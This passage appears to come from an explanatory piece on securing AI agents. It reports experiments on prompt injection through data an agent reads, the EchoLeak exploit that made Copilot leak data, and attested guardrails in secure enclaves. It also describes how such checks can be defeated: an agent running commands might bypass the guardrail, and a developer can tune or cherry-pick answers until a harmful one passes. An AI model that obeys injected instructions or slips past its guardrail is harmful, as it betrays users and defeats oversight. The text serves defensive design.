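In Nguyen and Husain's experiments, when an attacker tampered with the agent by replacing its system prompt, checking the prompt's hash raised the share of attacks stopped from 27% to 100%. When the attacker instead hid instructions in data that the agent read, the share was 51% without any checks and 52% with all of them. The hash of the system prompt is the same whether or not the data the agent reads is malicious. The success of these hidden instructions depended mainly on the model. Two of the five models stopped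 none of these attacks, while another stopped 93%.

Such attacks have also worked outside the laboratory. Forough and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak sensitive data without the user doing anything.

Ordinary code can limit the damage. If it lets the payment agent pay only accounts that an employee has approved, hidden text in an invoice can't redirect a payment to any other account. The text can still cause the model to pay an approved supplier for goods that never arrived.

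### What attested agent code shows

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system for proving that an agent's answers have passed a safety check. A guardrail is a program that inspects what an agent does and blocks what it judges unsafe. The user wants to know that the guardrail ran, while the developer wants to keep the agent's prompt secret. Their system works like this:

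1. A public program containing the guardrail starts in an AWS Nitro enclave, which measures it.
2. The developer loads the private agent into the running program. The measurement doesn't cover it.
3. A user sends a request. The agent answers, and the guardrail checks the answer.
4. The enclave produces an attestation document that contains the measurement and a hash of the request and the answer.
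5. The user compares the measurement with that of the public code, and the hash with the messages.

Jin and colleagues changed the guardrail's code in ten trials, the document in 100, and the answer in another 100. Verification correctly failed every time. Generating answers and running the guardrail took 25% to 38% longer with an enclave than without one, and each attestation added about a tenth of a second. The server they used cost about 18 times as much per hour as a small ordinary server that could run the agent.

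A valid attestation document shows that a specific guardrail checked a specific answer. It doesn't identify the agent, so the developer can replace the prompt between two answers without changing the measurement. If the private agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues therefore suggest letting the developer load only text that the program doesn't execute.

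The guardrail can also be wrong. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails Jin and colleagues tested, caught only 54% of unsafe content. Because the guardrail has to be public, a dishonest developer can practise on a private copy until a harmful answer passes. The developer could also generate ten answers and show the user one that passed, since the document covers only that answer. Jin and colleagues say their proof shouldn't be advertised as proof of safety.

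The value of attesting a check therefore depends on the kind of check. The payment agent's code compares an amount with 100, so the wording of an invoice can't change the result. A guardrail that uses a language model to judge whether an invoice looks honest can be just as authentic, but the invoice's wording can still lead to a wrong result.

### Exclusive control and the power to revoke

An agent that may be fooled needs someone who can stop it. This may conflict with exclusive control, which was the whole purpose of TEE_HEE, depending on what power the operator keeps.

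Stopping the agent doesn't require its key. The firm can tell the bank to refuse K, which doesn't let anyone sign as the agent. At worst, a dishonest employee could use this power to halt payments, which the host can already do by switching off the machine. TEE_HEE's developers could also shut it down, but if the wallet's private key existed only in the enclave's memory, doing so would have destroyed access to any ether in the wallet.

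In Drake's system, the registrar can disable a lost or compromised device, but tokens already issued remain valid until they expire, which should take five minutes at most. When InterSAGE cancels an agent's card, it also cancels the cards of all its sub-agents. This prevents a revoked agent from continuing to act through its sub-agents, but revoking one agent by mistake also stops every agent below it.

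Making an agent's identity recoverable conflicts with keeping it exclusive to one device. Drake lets an agent enrol a backup device, such as a USB key in a safe, which can restore the identity if the main device fails. But even while the main device works, anyone who opens the safe can use the key to act as the agent. Without a backup, losing the only device means losing the identity permanently. Drake permits locking an identity to a single device but advises against it for valuable systems such as medical robots. TEE_HEE made exclusivity temporary because X has no way to replace an account's owner without giving the new owner the password.

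The payment agent can avoid this choice because a new instance can register its own key after a crash, so the firm doesn't need to recover K. The firm could let any accountant suspend the agent immediately but require two managers to approve a replacement. The managers decide which instance may pay invoices, but as long as the bank also requires measurement M, they can't register their own key and pay without the limit.
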